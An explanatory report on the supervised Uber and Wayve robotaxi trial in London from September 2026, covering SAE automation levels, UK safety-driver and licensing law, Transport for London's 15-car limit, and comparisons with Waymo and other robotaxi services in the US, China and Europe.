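# Uber and Wayve's licence to carry passengers in self-driving cars in London

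## What is a robotaxi, and who regulates one in London?

A robotaxi is a car for hire that is driven by software, with or without a person on board who is ready to take over. London's first public robotaxi rides began on 3 September 2026. The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es that run driving software from the British company Wayve. Passengers book them through Uber, and a licensed driver sits behind the wheel of each one. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had licensed the cars as minicabs on 5 August. The approval is for a one-year trial of up to 15 vehicles, according to Caroline Russell in London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Russell chairs the transport committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor.

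Uber runs an app for ordering and paying for rides, nearly all with human drivers. The Wayve trips run under Uber's London operator's licence from TfL, according to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International. Two University of Cambridge PhD students founded Wayve in 2017, and the company makes software that drives a car using cameras and radar. London is the first city where that software carries paying passengers, according to DM News' *Paying Passengers To Ride Driverless Ubers In London Within Months*. Wayve is also working with carmakers such as Nissan and Stellantis to put its system into private cars.

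If a robotaxi is free when a passenger orders an Uber, the app offers it for about the same price as an ordinary ride, and anyone who declines gets an ordinary car and driver. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a trip in one of the cars two days before the launch. It drove past Westminster Abbey and the Houses of Parliament, through pedestrian crossings and roadworks, while the man in the driving seat kept his hands in his lap and the steering wheel turned by itself. The headline uses "driverless" loosely, since the word strictly means that nobody is in the driving seat. London Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026) likewise treats "driverless taxis" and "robotaxis" as the same thing, which is wrong if some robotaxis have drivers.

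### Levels of automation

Engineers try to avoid the confusion with a scale of six levels, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, a professional association of engineers in the car, lorry and aerospace industries. The association discourages the word "self-driving" because some people use it for a car with no driver present, others for a car whose driver is doing nothing, and others for a car that automates any part of the driving.

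The level depends on how the driving is divided between the person and the system. Driving here means controlling the steering and speed, watching the road and reacting to it, and coping when a part fails or conditions become too hard for the system. It does not include choosing the destination or the time of travel. At Level 0 a person does all the driving. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, but the driver still watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. Levels 1 and 2 are known as driver assistance, and adaptive cruise control is a familiar example. *Driverless cars in London*, a briefing from the London Assembly's research unit (Lewis, 2026), explains that it scans the road ahead with a radar or laser and speeds the car up or slows it down with the traffic.

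At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions. The person in the driving seat may stop watching, but must take over when the system asks. Mercedes-Benz has German approval for such a system on motorways at up to 95 km/h. A Level 4 system does not need anyone to take over. If something breaks, or the car is about to leave the area it can handle, the system brings the car to safety, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for roadside help. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless cars at this level in the United States. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Call for evidence* (2026) cites Waymo's own count of about 500,000 paid rides a week in the spring of 2026. Level 5 would mean a car that can go anywhere a reasonably skilled human driver can.

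Systems at Levels 1 to 4 are designed to work only in certain places and conditions, called their operational design domain. The domain might be a list of streets, or a whole town in any weather except snow. A robotaxi designed to work in only one city is therefore Level 4 at most, however well it drives there.

A higher level does not necessarily mean more capable software. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep out almost everything unexpected. SAE International considers a Level 3 car that can handle open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather considerably harder to build. The manufacturer assigns a car's level based on how it intends the system to work, and SAE International holds that no practical set of tests could determine it. So when Wayve and Uber announced "L4 autonomy trials" for the UK in June 2025, they were describing the system's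 intended design rather than reporting a test result.

### The safety driver and the law

The London rides count as Level 4 on this scale, although they may sound like Level 2 because a person watches the road throughout. According to SAE International, a system that its maker designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 on a test vehicle, even though a test driver has to supervise it and step in. Wayve's London cars are therefore in the same class as Waymo's American ones on SAE's scale, but British law treats them differently.

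Lewis notes that the Department for Transport (DfT), the ministry responsible for self-driving policy, no longer uses the levels. It instead uses a test from the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which a vehicle is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. On that basis, the DfT's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) distinguishes trials, which use a safety driver, from pilots, which do not.

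A safety driver sits in the driving seat, watches the software and takes control when necessary, which engineers call a takeover or a disengagement. Under the Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), safety drivers had to watch both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and be ready to step in even if the software gave no warning. They were responsible for the car's safe operation in both manual and automated mode. They could not look at a phone, because the ordinary ban on screens unrelated to the journey still applied. The department also advised them to keep their eyes where a normal driver's would be, to avoid distracting other motorists.

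The ministry revised the code on 24 June 2026 to simplify its requirements for safety drivers. A day earlier, in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, a letter from the DfT to the London Assembly, Connick (2026) had restated the core requirement that a competent person with the right class of driving licence must always be ready, able and willing to take control.

The man with his hands in his lap was therefore legally driving. Under *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, trial cars do not count as "self-driving" because the safety driver has the same responsibility as any other driver. By contrast, according to a chart of the SAE levels in *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the education campaign PAVE, American motorists using a Level 3, 4 or 5 system are not driving, even in the driver's seat. However, that chart is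 meant for owners of finished products, while a safety driver is supervising a system still in development.

Suppose the same Mustang makes the same trip twice, using the same software. On the first trip, a safety driver is in the car and is responsible if it runs a red light, as any minicab driver would be. On the second, the driving seat is empty and the government has "listed" the car, meaning it has officially found that the car can drive itself safely in at least some conditions. If the car causes an accident while driving itself, the 2018 Act makes the insurer liable. The company that runs the service and its partners must keep the software up to date, maintain the car and respond when something goes wrong. Passengers are not responsible for how the car drives on either trip.

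A car can count as supervised on one trip and driverless on the next while running the same software, because the distinction depends on who is responsible. Before the government lists a car, it expects evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but a trial with a safety driver requires no such finding.

You can't always tell which arrangement is in force by looking at the driving seat. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government plans to bring fully into effect in the second half of 2027, provides for a "user-in-charge", who sits in the driving seat while the car drives itself. They don't have to watch the road, but must take over if the car requests it. Until they have to take over, they are largely immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission, the official law reform bodies that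 proposed the idea, argued that "Humans either pay attention or they do not", so someone allowed to look away cannot fairly be blamed for missing a hazard. Conversely, the 2023 code allowed a safety operator to supervise a car from somewhere else, so a trial could in principle go ahead with an empty driving seat and a person still legally in charge. In a pilot, remote staff may only advise the software.

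### Black cabs and minicabs

London has two kinds of car for hire, and Transport for London's (TfL's) *Guide to taxis and private hire* sets out the differences. A black cab, or taxi, may pick up anyone who hails it in the street, finds it at a rank or books it. TfL sets the metered fares. Every black cab can carry a wheelchair user, and every driver has passed an exam called the Knowledge of London.

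A private hire vehicle (PHV), commonly called a minicab, may carry only passengers who have booked in advance through an operator with a TfL licence. It cannot use taxi ranks or look for customers in the street. TfL does not regulate the fare, but the operator must give an accurate estimate before the journey unless it has already agreed a price with the passenger. Many kinds of vehicle qualify, from small saloons to limousines.

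A Wayve car sent by Uber is legally a minicab, like any other Uber, so despite the name "robotaxi", nobody can hail one on the street in London. Private hire law requires the operator, the vehicle and the driver to hold licences from the same authority, as Transport for London (TfL, 2025) explained to a parliamentary committee. Uber already had its operator's licence, and the safety drivers hold TfL private hire licences. The August decision added the third licence, for the cars.

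Much of this law assumes there is a driver. For example, before each trip the operator must send the passenger a confirmation with the driver's first name and licence number and, if the passenger can receive one, a photograph. The Law Commissions found a deeper problem, which Connick summarises. A car club lends people a car and a minicab firm drives them somewhere, but once a car can take its user to the destination by itself, it is hard to say which of these services a business is providing. Parliament responded by creating a national automated passenger services (APS) permit, which replaces taxi and private hire licensing for the services it covers.

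### Who decides what

A company that wants to test a car in London with a safety driver and no passengers needs no special permit. It must follow the law on driving, roadworthiness and insurance, and the ministry expects it to follow the trialling code. Transport for London's *TfL's approach to automated vehicles* (2025) says that such trials do not always need TfL's permission either. Waymo was testing in this way in spring 2026, with a fleet of 100 cars. Uber and Wayve needed TfL's permission because they wanted to carry passengers for hire.

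Two national agencies would also be involved if the cars had no driver. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) already enforces standards for lorries and buses, and the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA) approves new types of vehicle.

| Body | Supervised rides on private hire licences | Driverless service |
|---|---|---|
| TfL | Licenses the operator, the car and the driver | Gives or refuses consent to the service in London |
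| DfT | Writes the code of practice for trials | Sets national policy; its minister, the Secretary of State, lists cars that can drive themselves |
| DVSA | Has no permit to grant | Grants or refuses the APS permit, then monitors the service and can suspend or withdraw the permit |
| VCA | Makes no finding on whether the car can drive itself | Assesses whether the car can drive itself safely and legally, and exempts it from rules it cannot meet, such as the one against leaving a vehicle unattended |

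Both agencies act for the Secretary of State, so a driverless service would answer mainly to national government. TfL could still block the service, because the DVSA needs the consent of the local licensing authority to grant a permit for a taxi-like service. The government's guidance leaves the VCA and DVSA to judge how well the car drives. It suggests that local authorities consider such things as where the cars would pick people up, whether they would drive around empty between bookings, and how the service would fit with the rest of the transport network.

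Connick defends the split by arguing that national permits keep safety standards the same across Great Britain, while the consent power gives cities a say over what happens on their streets. In June 2026 the ministry had no plans to change these roles, though it intended to review them as more self-driving cars arrived.

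## What did Transport for London license in August 2026?

On 5 August 2026, TfL granted private hire licences for Mustangs that Wayve had fitted with six cameras, radar and its driving software. Wayve and Uber announced the decision without saying how many cars it covered. A TfL spokesperson told Bloomberg that the limit was 15 cars for one year, in a story that ran in The Star as *Uber, Wayve win licenses for supervised robotaxis in London*.

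TfL confirmed that the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, not as "automated vehicles", according to newmobility.news' *London clears Wayve and Uber for supervised robotaxi rides* (2026). It would therefore be misleading to call this a robotaxi licence.

Wayve's self-driving software was already on London's roads before TfL's decision. The company has tested there since 2018, and TfL has no say over road testing, as the London Assembly Transport Committee explained in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). In July, Wayve's cars could already drive themselves in London with a safety driver watching, and from September the public could book them.

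### A licence for a minicab

TfL licenses London's minicabs under the Private Hire Vehicles (London) Act 1998. The Act requires TfL to license a car if it is safe, comfortable, mechanically sound, insured and suitable for the work in type, size and design, and if it does not look like a black cab. These criteria apply to the vehicle, and the Act covers the quality of driving through a separate licence for the driver, so it has no test of how well software drives.

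Transport for London (TfL) had to approve the added equipment. Any aftermarket modification to a licensed minicab needs TfL's permission first, according to *Taxi & private hire*, its guidance page for the trade. The page gives the example of partition screens between driver and passengers, which the vehicle-testing companies Millbrook and HORIBA MIRA assess for specific models. In July 2026, TfL said the same rule covered cars not yet licensed, as *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis* reported.

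After the August decision, a TfL spokesperson said that experts had assessed Wayve's modifications, such as the six cameras, and found that "they do not compromise passenger safety" (Radio X, *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences*, 2026). The companies said more broadly that the inspection confirmed the cars meet all of TfL's policy and safety standards, in a statement reproduced in *Wayve and Uber receive private hire vehicle licences from Transport for London* (James, 2026). TfL's wording is more useful because it specifies what the experts assessed. They found that the modifications had not made the Mustang a less safe minicab, which is a much smaller claim than saying that the software drives as well as a person.

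On 28 September, nearly four weeks after the launch, TfL said it had cleared the modifications for trials of up to 15 cars, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026). The modified cars keep their private hire licences, and a licensed driver is responsible for each one.

TfL had changed its position quickly. After Uber announced in 2025 that it planned driverless trials, TfL thought such a service was unlikely to fall under taxi or private hire licensing, according to *NEW SET OF RULES* in TaxiPoint, a news site for the cab trade. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, later told the London Assembly that no autonomous vehicle could yet carry paying passengers under the existing rules (TaxiPoint, *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*). On 29 April, Stonham (2026) still described that warning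 as TfL's position in *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*.

The presence of a driver explains most of the difference. In the BBC article *London's driverless revolution*, TfL said private hire licensing remained open where a vehicle "retains a driver who is responsible for the driving task". The BBC's reporter had heard that Uber wanted to use this route, though the company had not confirmed it. The reporter expected the move to be contentious. But Lord's comment seems broad enough to cover cars with drivers too. It is unclear whether Wayve altered its cars between April and August or TfL took a different view of its own standards.

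### The triple lock

The August licences completed what Uber and Wayve call the "triple-lock", in which one authority licenses the operator, the driver and the car. A passenger can therefore take a complaint about any of them to one regulator. The triple-lock rule does not stop cars licensed elsewhere from working in London. Transport for London complained to Parliament in 2025 that drivers and vehicles licensed in one area can work mainly or even entirely in another.

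Uber is the licensed operator and takes the bookings without Wayve's involvement. The headline of TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL* is wrong about the licence, but the article correctly describes vehicle licences. Wayve would also need an operator's licence to sell rides through its own app.

TfL has refused to renew Uber's licence twice before. In September 2017, it said Uber was not "fit and proper" to hold one, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes and obtained background checks on drivers. Uber kept operating while it appealed, and in June 2018 a magistrates' court gave it a 15-month licence. TfL refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorised drivers could upload their photographs to other drivers' accounts and had carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. A court again ruled in Uber's favour in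 September 2020.

The 2019 dispute was about whether the right person was in the driving seat. That also matters in the Wayve trial, because a trip without a TfL-licensed driver at the wheel would be illegal, however well the software performed.

### What the driver answers for

The trips also run under the government's code of practice for trialling automated vehicles. Its 2023 version set out the safety driver's duties and expected companies to train these drivers and write a safety case (a documented argument that the trial is safe enough to go ahead). It also expected them to fit a recorder that shows whether the car was in manual or automated mode, so that investigators could reconstruct a crash. Before the trial began, the App Drivers' and Couriers' Union was worried about the drivers' legal position. In *ADCU ACCUSES TFL OF ABANDONING DRIVERS* (2026), published on 15 June by the trade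 newspaper PHTM, the union asked whether safety drivers would need private hire licences, and whether the driver or the company would be liable for a technical fault or an accident. Safety drivers do need the licences, but liability is less clear. The driver answers for driving offences, but a fault might come too suddenly for any driver to correct. The 2018 Act makes insurers liable only for listed cars, so anyone injured in such a crash would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products.

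Popa (2026) argues in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the driver is there for a legal reason rather than a technical one. A national permit that can allow trips without a driver has existed since 15 May, but Uber and Wayve chose the older route, which requires a driver. This explanation is correct but incomplete, because the companies may have chosen the older route because they were not ready to remove the driver, or because it was quicker. No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the new permit process by early September. The choice of licence is therefore weak evidence about whether the software could drive unsupervised.

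### From plan to launch

Wayve and Uber announced plans for a driverless pilot in London on 10 June 2025, according to a London Assembly press release. Auto Express reported that Uber had not confirmed how the pilot would work or whether the public could take part. Trials of self-driving Ubers were still expected in spring 2026, according to a Greater London Authority research paper from that January.

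No passenger rides took place in the spring. In June, Uber opened an interest list for Londoners who wanted to try the cars, and said the technology was "tested and ready to go". Around the same time, TfL told the drivers' union that it had taken no part in discussions and that no operator had formally approached it. If that was up to date, the formal process of application, inspection and licensing took about seven weeks at most. Only the cars needed new licences, which helps explain the speed.

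More than 100,000 people had joined the list by 5 August. The companies planned to give some early rides later in the summer and use their feedback to prepare for the full launch. By then, the plan for the opening phase included a driver. Caroline Russell of the Assembly's transport committee said on the day of the decision that Uber and Wayve "had been clear" about this, according to the London Assembly. She said she did not expect TfL to consent to driverless operation at that stage, because the committee still had many questions about how the companies would keep passengers safe.

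Siddartha Khastgir, who heads research on safe autonomy at WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, was more positive. In a university statement, he called the step timely and responsible, and said its immediate value was the safety evidence it could generate. He also warned against assuming that technology tested elsewhere was ready for London.

Public rides began on 3 September, in minicabs with a driver in the front seat. The companies held a party near Westminster that night, which Kersley (2026) describes in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*. The government had originally promised that driverless services like Wayve's would arrive by the spring of 2026.

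### A ride from booking to drop-off

When a passenger orders an UberX, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort, the app may match them with a Wayve Mustang. The passenger sees the fare in advance and, according to Wayve (2026), pays nothing extra for the software. They can switch to an ordinary car at any point before the Mustang arrives.

At launch, the service covered all of London except the airports, so a trip might involve a suburban dual carriageway or a one-lane street in the City. The area is unusually large for so few cars, so the nearest Wayve car will often be too far away to be worth sending.

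When the car arrives, the passenger unlocks the doors with the app. Uber designed the screen inside, which works in 64 languages. The passenger can use it to start the trip and see the car's planned path, which helps nervous passengers by showing a turn before the steering wheel moves.

If something goes wrong during the trip, the safety driver can take the wheel or brake, according to *Uber and Wayve debut robotaxi service in London* (2026), an Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg. The companies say the driver can also provide support on board. A passenger who feels ill or needs help getting out can therefore ask the driver. On a driverless trip, the company would have to provide that help another way.

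The position of the drivers' hands varied between trips. On the Westminster trip that a New York Times reporter took on 1 September, the driver kept his hands in his lap. An Associated Press photograph from the same day shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene. Olivia Solon of Bloomberg, who rode in a car that week, saw the driver's hands hovering over the steering wheel, according to Popa. On an earlier test drive in north London, Autocar found that the driver kept his hands off the wheel for much of the route while the software handled a right turn into heavy traffic, according to DM News' *London's first autonomous taxi ride sparks debate*.

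Either posture can be consistent with the driver's duty to stay ready, though a hand hovering over the wheel will reach it sooner than one in the lap. The difference may be due to the individual driver or to how hard the road was at the time. These accounts show that the software was doing most of the driving in ordinary London traffic, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it needs help. There were only a few rides, and the New York Times reporter interviewed Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, in the back seat of one of the cars.

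### Twelve cars or fifteen?

Kersley counted 12 Wayve cars on the Uber app at launch, while The Irish Times, carrying a New York Times story, reported 15. The most likely explanation is that 12 cars were in service on the first day and TfL allows up to 15. TfL has consistently described 15 as a maximum, and the companies said only that the rollout was small.

In either case, few Londoners will get a ride. Kersley puts the number of other licensed drivers on the app at 45,000, or 3,750 for every Wayve car. If each of the 12 cars made 20 trips a day, it would take them almost 14 months to give one ride to each of the 100,000 people on the interest list, and the trial lasts only a year.

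The limit also puzzled the taxi trade. TfL has long maintained that it cannot cap the number of minicabs in London, because the law obliges it to license every car that meets the requirements. Successive governments have agreed that a cap would need new primary legislation. TaxiPoint's *London 'robocab' cap sparks awkward question* asked how TfL could stop at 15 Mustangs. An identical sixteenth car would seem to meet the same requirements. TaxiPoint suggested that the limit might be a condition of a temporary trial with a single operator.

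TfL's statement of 28 September suggests a more specific answer, because it ties the 15-car limit to the approval of the modifications. An ordinary Mach-E that meets the requirements is entitled to a licence, but one with Wayve's equipment first needs TfL to approve that equipment, which it did for up to 15 cars. This would explain the limit without implying that TfL can cap the number of ordinary minicabs. However, this is only an inference from a short statement, and a company that wanted more than 15 cars might dispute it.

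### The service since September

On launch day, TfL said it would "closely monitor" the cars and "take immediate action if passenger safety is compromised". The rides were still supervised on 1 November, according to EconoTimes. By then the mayor, Sadiq Khan, was lobbying for TfL to have more power over automated vehicles and had raised the possibility of capping their numbers.

Uber and Wayve would need separate approval to remove the driver. Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's autonomous vehicle business, said at the launch that the process was "still playing out", and it was not clear how long it would take. Kendall declined to guess when regulators would allow a wider rollout, but analysts have suggested 2027 or even 2028. A private hire vehicle licence lasts one year, so those granted in August 2026 will need renewing around the time the government plans to bring the rest of the Automated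 Vehicles Act into force.

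## Where else do robotaxis run, and is London early for Europe?

London's trial is tiny by international standards. Uber and Wayve may run up to 15 cars, while Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, had about 4,000 driverless cars in October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) takes the Waymo figure from the news site Semafor. People familiar with Waymo's plans told Semafor that the company wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. Waymo would have to double its fleet in about ten weeks to reach the first target, so it is safer to treat both targets as ambitions.

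### Waymo and its American rivals

Waymo discloses little about how many cars it runs in each place. Bloomberg tried to work out the numbers around the start of September, and *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's figures with the size of each service area.

| Metropolitan area | Waymo cars, September 2026 | Service area (sq km) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 860 |
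| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 310 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | More than 900 |
| Austin (through Uber) | More than 300 | More than 390 |
| Atlanta (through Uber) | More than 200 | More than 260 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 150 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 130 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | More than 155 |
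| Denver | Dozens | 155 |

Greater London covers about 1,570 square kilometres, far more than any of these areas, and the Wayve cars serve all of it except the airports. That is about one car for every 105 square kilometres, compared with more than one per square kilometre in San Francisco.

Counts of the cities Waymo serves vary slightly. The trade site Just Auto counted 11 in April. At the start of September, Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas, while Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities. Waymo opened in Las Vegas two weeks later (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*), bringing Compton's count to 15. By then Waymo had reported more than 20 million completed trips.

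The best ride figures are for California, because companies there must report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo's own figure of 500,000 rides a week nationwide dates from the spring, before it launched in several more cities, so the national total is probably higher now.

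Based on these sources, Los Angeles and San Francisco have at least 2,100 Waymos between them, so the average car there makes at most about 24 trips a day. If all 4,000 cars were that busy, Waymo would provide about 680,000 rides a week. The true number is likely lower, since cars in newly opened cities probably have fewer customers. The four million rides a month in Herger's headline, which ends in a question mark, would require more than 5,500 cars at the Californian rate.

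Two other American companies carry passengers. Amazon's Zoox opened in Las Vegas in September 2025, offering free rides in a vehicle without a steering wheel. Tesla began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, and started offering some rides without the employee in January 2026. Stumpf still described Waymo as the clear leader in October 2026.

### The Chinese companies

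Three Chinese companies run large robotaxi services at home and are now expanding into Europe. Baidu, best known for its search engine, owns Apollo Go, which reported an average of more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. By the companies' own counts, Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in late November 2025 and WeRide had nearly 750 at the end of October 2025. These figures are probably too low for December 2026, since Pony.ai alone planned to have more than 3,000 cars by the end of the year.

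All three have found partners that have customers in Europe. Baidu is working with Lyft and Uber in London, and Pony.ai with Uber and the Croatian company Verne in Zagreb. WeRide and Uber chose Madrid as their first European city and Zurich as their second, according to Gasgoo's *Zurich Gives Green Light to Robotaxis* (2026).

### London among the European services

London is one of the first European cities where the public can pay for a robotaxi ride, but paid rides began in Zagreb almost five months earlier. The table lists European services that had carried passengers by early December 2026, in the order they started.

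| Service | Who can ride | Fare | Safety driver | Fleet | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zagreb, Verne | Public | Paid | Yes | Due to reach 30 | 8 April 2026 |
| Hamburg, Moia | Selected residents who registered | Free | Yes | 10 | 15 July 2026 |
| London, Uber and Wayve | Public | Paid | Yes | Up to 15 | 3 September 2026 |
| Zagreb, Verne's driverless tests | Invited riders | Not a commercial service | No | Some of Verne's cars | September 2026 |
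| Furttal, near Zurich, Iamo | Public | Paid | Yes | 3 | 28 September 2026 |

Verne is one of the businesses associated with Mate Rimac, the Croatian maker of electric sports cars. Its service uses Pony.ai's driving system, and members of the public have been able to book and pay through Verne's app since 8 April, according to Pony.ai's press release, *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026). Trained operators rode in the cars from the start, as Tech.eu reported in *Verne launches Europe's first commercial robotaxi service in Zagreb* (2026), so the arrangement resembled London's.

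Uber launched self-driving rides in Zagreb weeks before London. It added the Zagreb cars to its app in August, and AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Verne and Ponyai. launch autonomous rides in Zagreb* describes this as the first time anyone in Europe could book an autonomous vehicle with the company.

Hamburg also started before London, though on more restricted terms. Moia, a Volkswagen subsidiary, runs minibuses there that pick up several people travelling in the same direction. At the launch, only selected residents who had registered in advance could book one, according to trend.at's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026). The rides are free and have safety operators on board, according to Popa's *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg* (2026).

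By 3 December, more than 1,000 people in Hamburg could book a ride, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. Hochbahn, the city's public transport company, has another ten self-driving buses and hopes to let its staff ride in them from January 2027. Both fleets belong to a project with an original budget of €52 million, half of it from the federal government. The project was due to finish in October but now runs until the end of June 2027. The organisers want to make self-driving buses bookable as part of public transport, whereas Uber offers the Wayve cars alongside its ordinary ones.

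The Swiss service, Iamo, runs in the Furttal, a valley outside Zurich, partly because its organisers think self-driving cars could be most useful where fewer people live. The valley also has a suburban railway, so they can test how well the cars connect with trains. Corriere del Ticino's *Arrivano i robotaxi anche in Svizzera* (2026) gave the starting date as 28 September, after a year of testing.

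Iamo's three cars run from 1pm to 5pm and stop only at about 100 designated places in four municipalities, according to Le News' *Switzerland's first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026). A ten-kilometre trip costs about 8.50 Swiss francs, compared with roughly 44 francs in a conventional Zurich taxi. Rychlewska (2026) reported in *Robotaxis im Furttal absolvieren rund 100 Fahrten* that passengers still made only about 100 bookings in the first month. That is about one per car per day. The short hours and fixed stops may explain much of the low use, so the figure is weak evidence of demand in a large city.

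Zagreb's service has been busier, but it is also small. Verne provided more than 5,000 rides there between April and mid-October, according to *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje* (2026). Waymo provides that many in California in about two and a half hours. London's launch was early for Europe, but every European service is still small enough to count as a trial.

### Has anyone launched a driverless service in Europe?

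Several American and Chinese cities had fully autonomous passenger services by October 2026, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee. People had also ridden through Zagreb in cars with no one in the driving seat by then, though the committee wrote that fully autonomous services had "yet to be launched in Europe" and that London could be the first.

Pony.ai and Verne announced those rides in September. The 22-kilometre route links Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport, according to Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*. EVwire, a news site about electric vehicles, describes them as test rides for invited passengers, although Popa reports that passengers book through the Uber app, which would make them look like a normal public service.

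Later reports support EVwire's account. In mid-October, Oslobođenje's *Verne u Zagrebu pokreće uslugu potpuno autonomne vožnje, bez vozača u vozilu* (2026) reported that the driverless service would start with company employees and probably open to everyone in 2027. Verne also planned to extend the routes to more than 100 kilometres. On 3 December, Zagreb still had to change a city rule before driverless commercial rides could begin, according to Antunović's *Tomašević priprema grad za Rimčeve robotaksije, otvara im gotovo sve ulice!* (2026). Popa may have confused the tests with the supervised Zagreb rides, which Uber was already offering.

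The committee was therefore right only if by "passenger service" it meant a commercial service open to the public, excluding test rides for guests. This affects its suggestion that London could be first, because Verne has already carried passengers without a driver and Wayve's London service has not. Zagreb's city government also seems keen on the cars. Antunović reports that its proposed rule change would not confine them to particular roads or districts.

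Estonia may be a second exception to the committee's statement. The Berlin start-up Bliq AI fits Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars with a roof-mounted kit of sensors, cameras and computers, and its cars already drive in Tallinn without a safety driver, according to Kugoth (2026), in *Autonomes Fahren im ÖPNV*. They are an exception only if they carry passengers, and they may be test cars running empty.

### Cities with plans

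In other European cities, companies have announced more robotaxi services than they have opened to passengers. In June 2026, Uber and WeRide planned to open a commercial service in Zurich before the end of the year. In *Uber and WeRide to bring self-driving taxis to Zurich* (2026), Swissinfo expected the service to make Zurich the first Swiss region with on-demand self-driving taxis, but a separate service, Iamo, has since made the Furttal the first.

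Waymo announced in August that it would come to Munich. It planned first to map the streets and test with specialist drivers at the wheel (Digital Journal, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*, 2026), then to open a service in 2027 (Holt, *Waymo is expanding to Germany, with service in Munich planned for 2027*, 2026). It is also aiming for 2027 in Madrid, where Spain has approved its tests, according to EconoTimes.

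The projects in Luxembourg and Oslo began as tests. Pony.ai, working with the local coach company Emile Weber, received a permit to test in Luxembourg in April 2025. Oslo's public transport authority, Ruter, said in 2025 that it would try out self-driving Volkswagen minibuses in 2026. A test permit or a partnership does not mean a company is close to selling rides, so neither announcement puts Luxembourg or Oslo ahead of London.

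European law may also slow the move from trials to large fleets. Croatia approved the driverless Zagreb rides under its national rules, so the approval applies only there. The only EU-wide route for approving a fully automated car is limited to 1,500 vehicles a year, according to Popa, while Pony.ai and Verne want more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. This limit does not apply in London because Britain is outside the EU and has its own system. For the same reason, a company that wins approval in Zagreb or Munich cannot use it in London.

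### Waymo in London

Waymo, the rival with the most driverless experience, has missed the earliest date it gave for London. In October 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it intended to offer rides "with no human behind the wheel" in London in 2026. Passengers would book through its own app, and a company called Moove would look after the cars.

Waymo gave a more specific timetable in January. At an event in the London Transport Museum, it spoke of a pilot in April and a public service as early as September, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). Coast FM's *Driverless cars are coming to London 'this year'* (2026), published the same week, instead reported a launch in the last quarter of the year. September was probably the best case rather than a promise, particularly as both dates depended on the government.

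In January, Waymo had about 24 cars in London, all driven by people to map the streets and collect data. By April, the software was driving, with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said its staff had by then covered tens of thousands of miles on London roads, and it had used the data to build a simulated London to train its system in. The fleet had grown to 100 cars by the spring, several times as many as in the Wayve trial.

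However, by late August Waymo had none of the approvals it needed, according to Popa. The Assembly committee's October report still described companies as hoping to launch passenger services before the end of the year. Waymo now looks very unlikely to meet its aim of doing so in 2026, with less than four weeks left.

Waymo could have tried to open sooner with licensed minicab drivers, as Uber and Wayve did, but it has focused its London campaign on cars with nobody in the driving seat. As a result, Uber and Wayve are ahead of it in London with up to 15 supervised cars, even though Waymo has thousands of driverless cars in America.

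### Baidu, Lyft and Uber

Baidu is entering London through other companies' apps. One of its partners is Freenow, a European taxi app that the American ride-hailing company Lyft bought in 2025. Freenow and Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, began testing in Brent, a borough in north-west London, on 28 July 2026, with safety operators in the cars. EconoTimes reports that they expect to carry the public in 2027 but have not said whether those rides will be driverless. The RT6, an electric car that Baidu designed as a robotaxi, was demonstrated in London on 22 October.

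The 2027 date alone does not show how far Lyft and Baidu are behind Uber. If their rides have safety drivers, they will be offering much the same service as Uber and Wayve, about a year later. If the rides are driverless, Lyft and Baidu will need the same approvals as Waymo.

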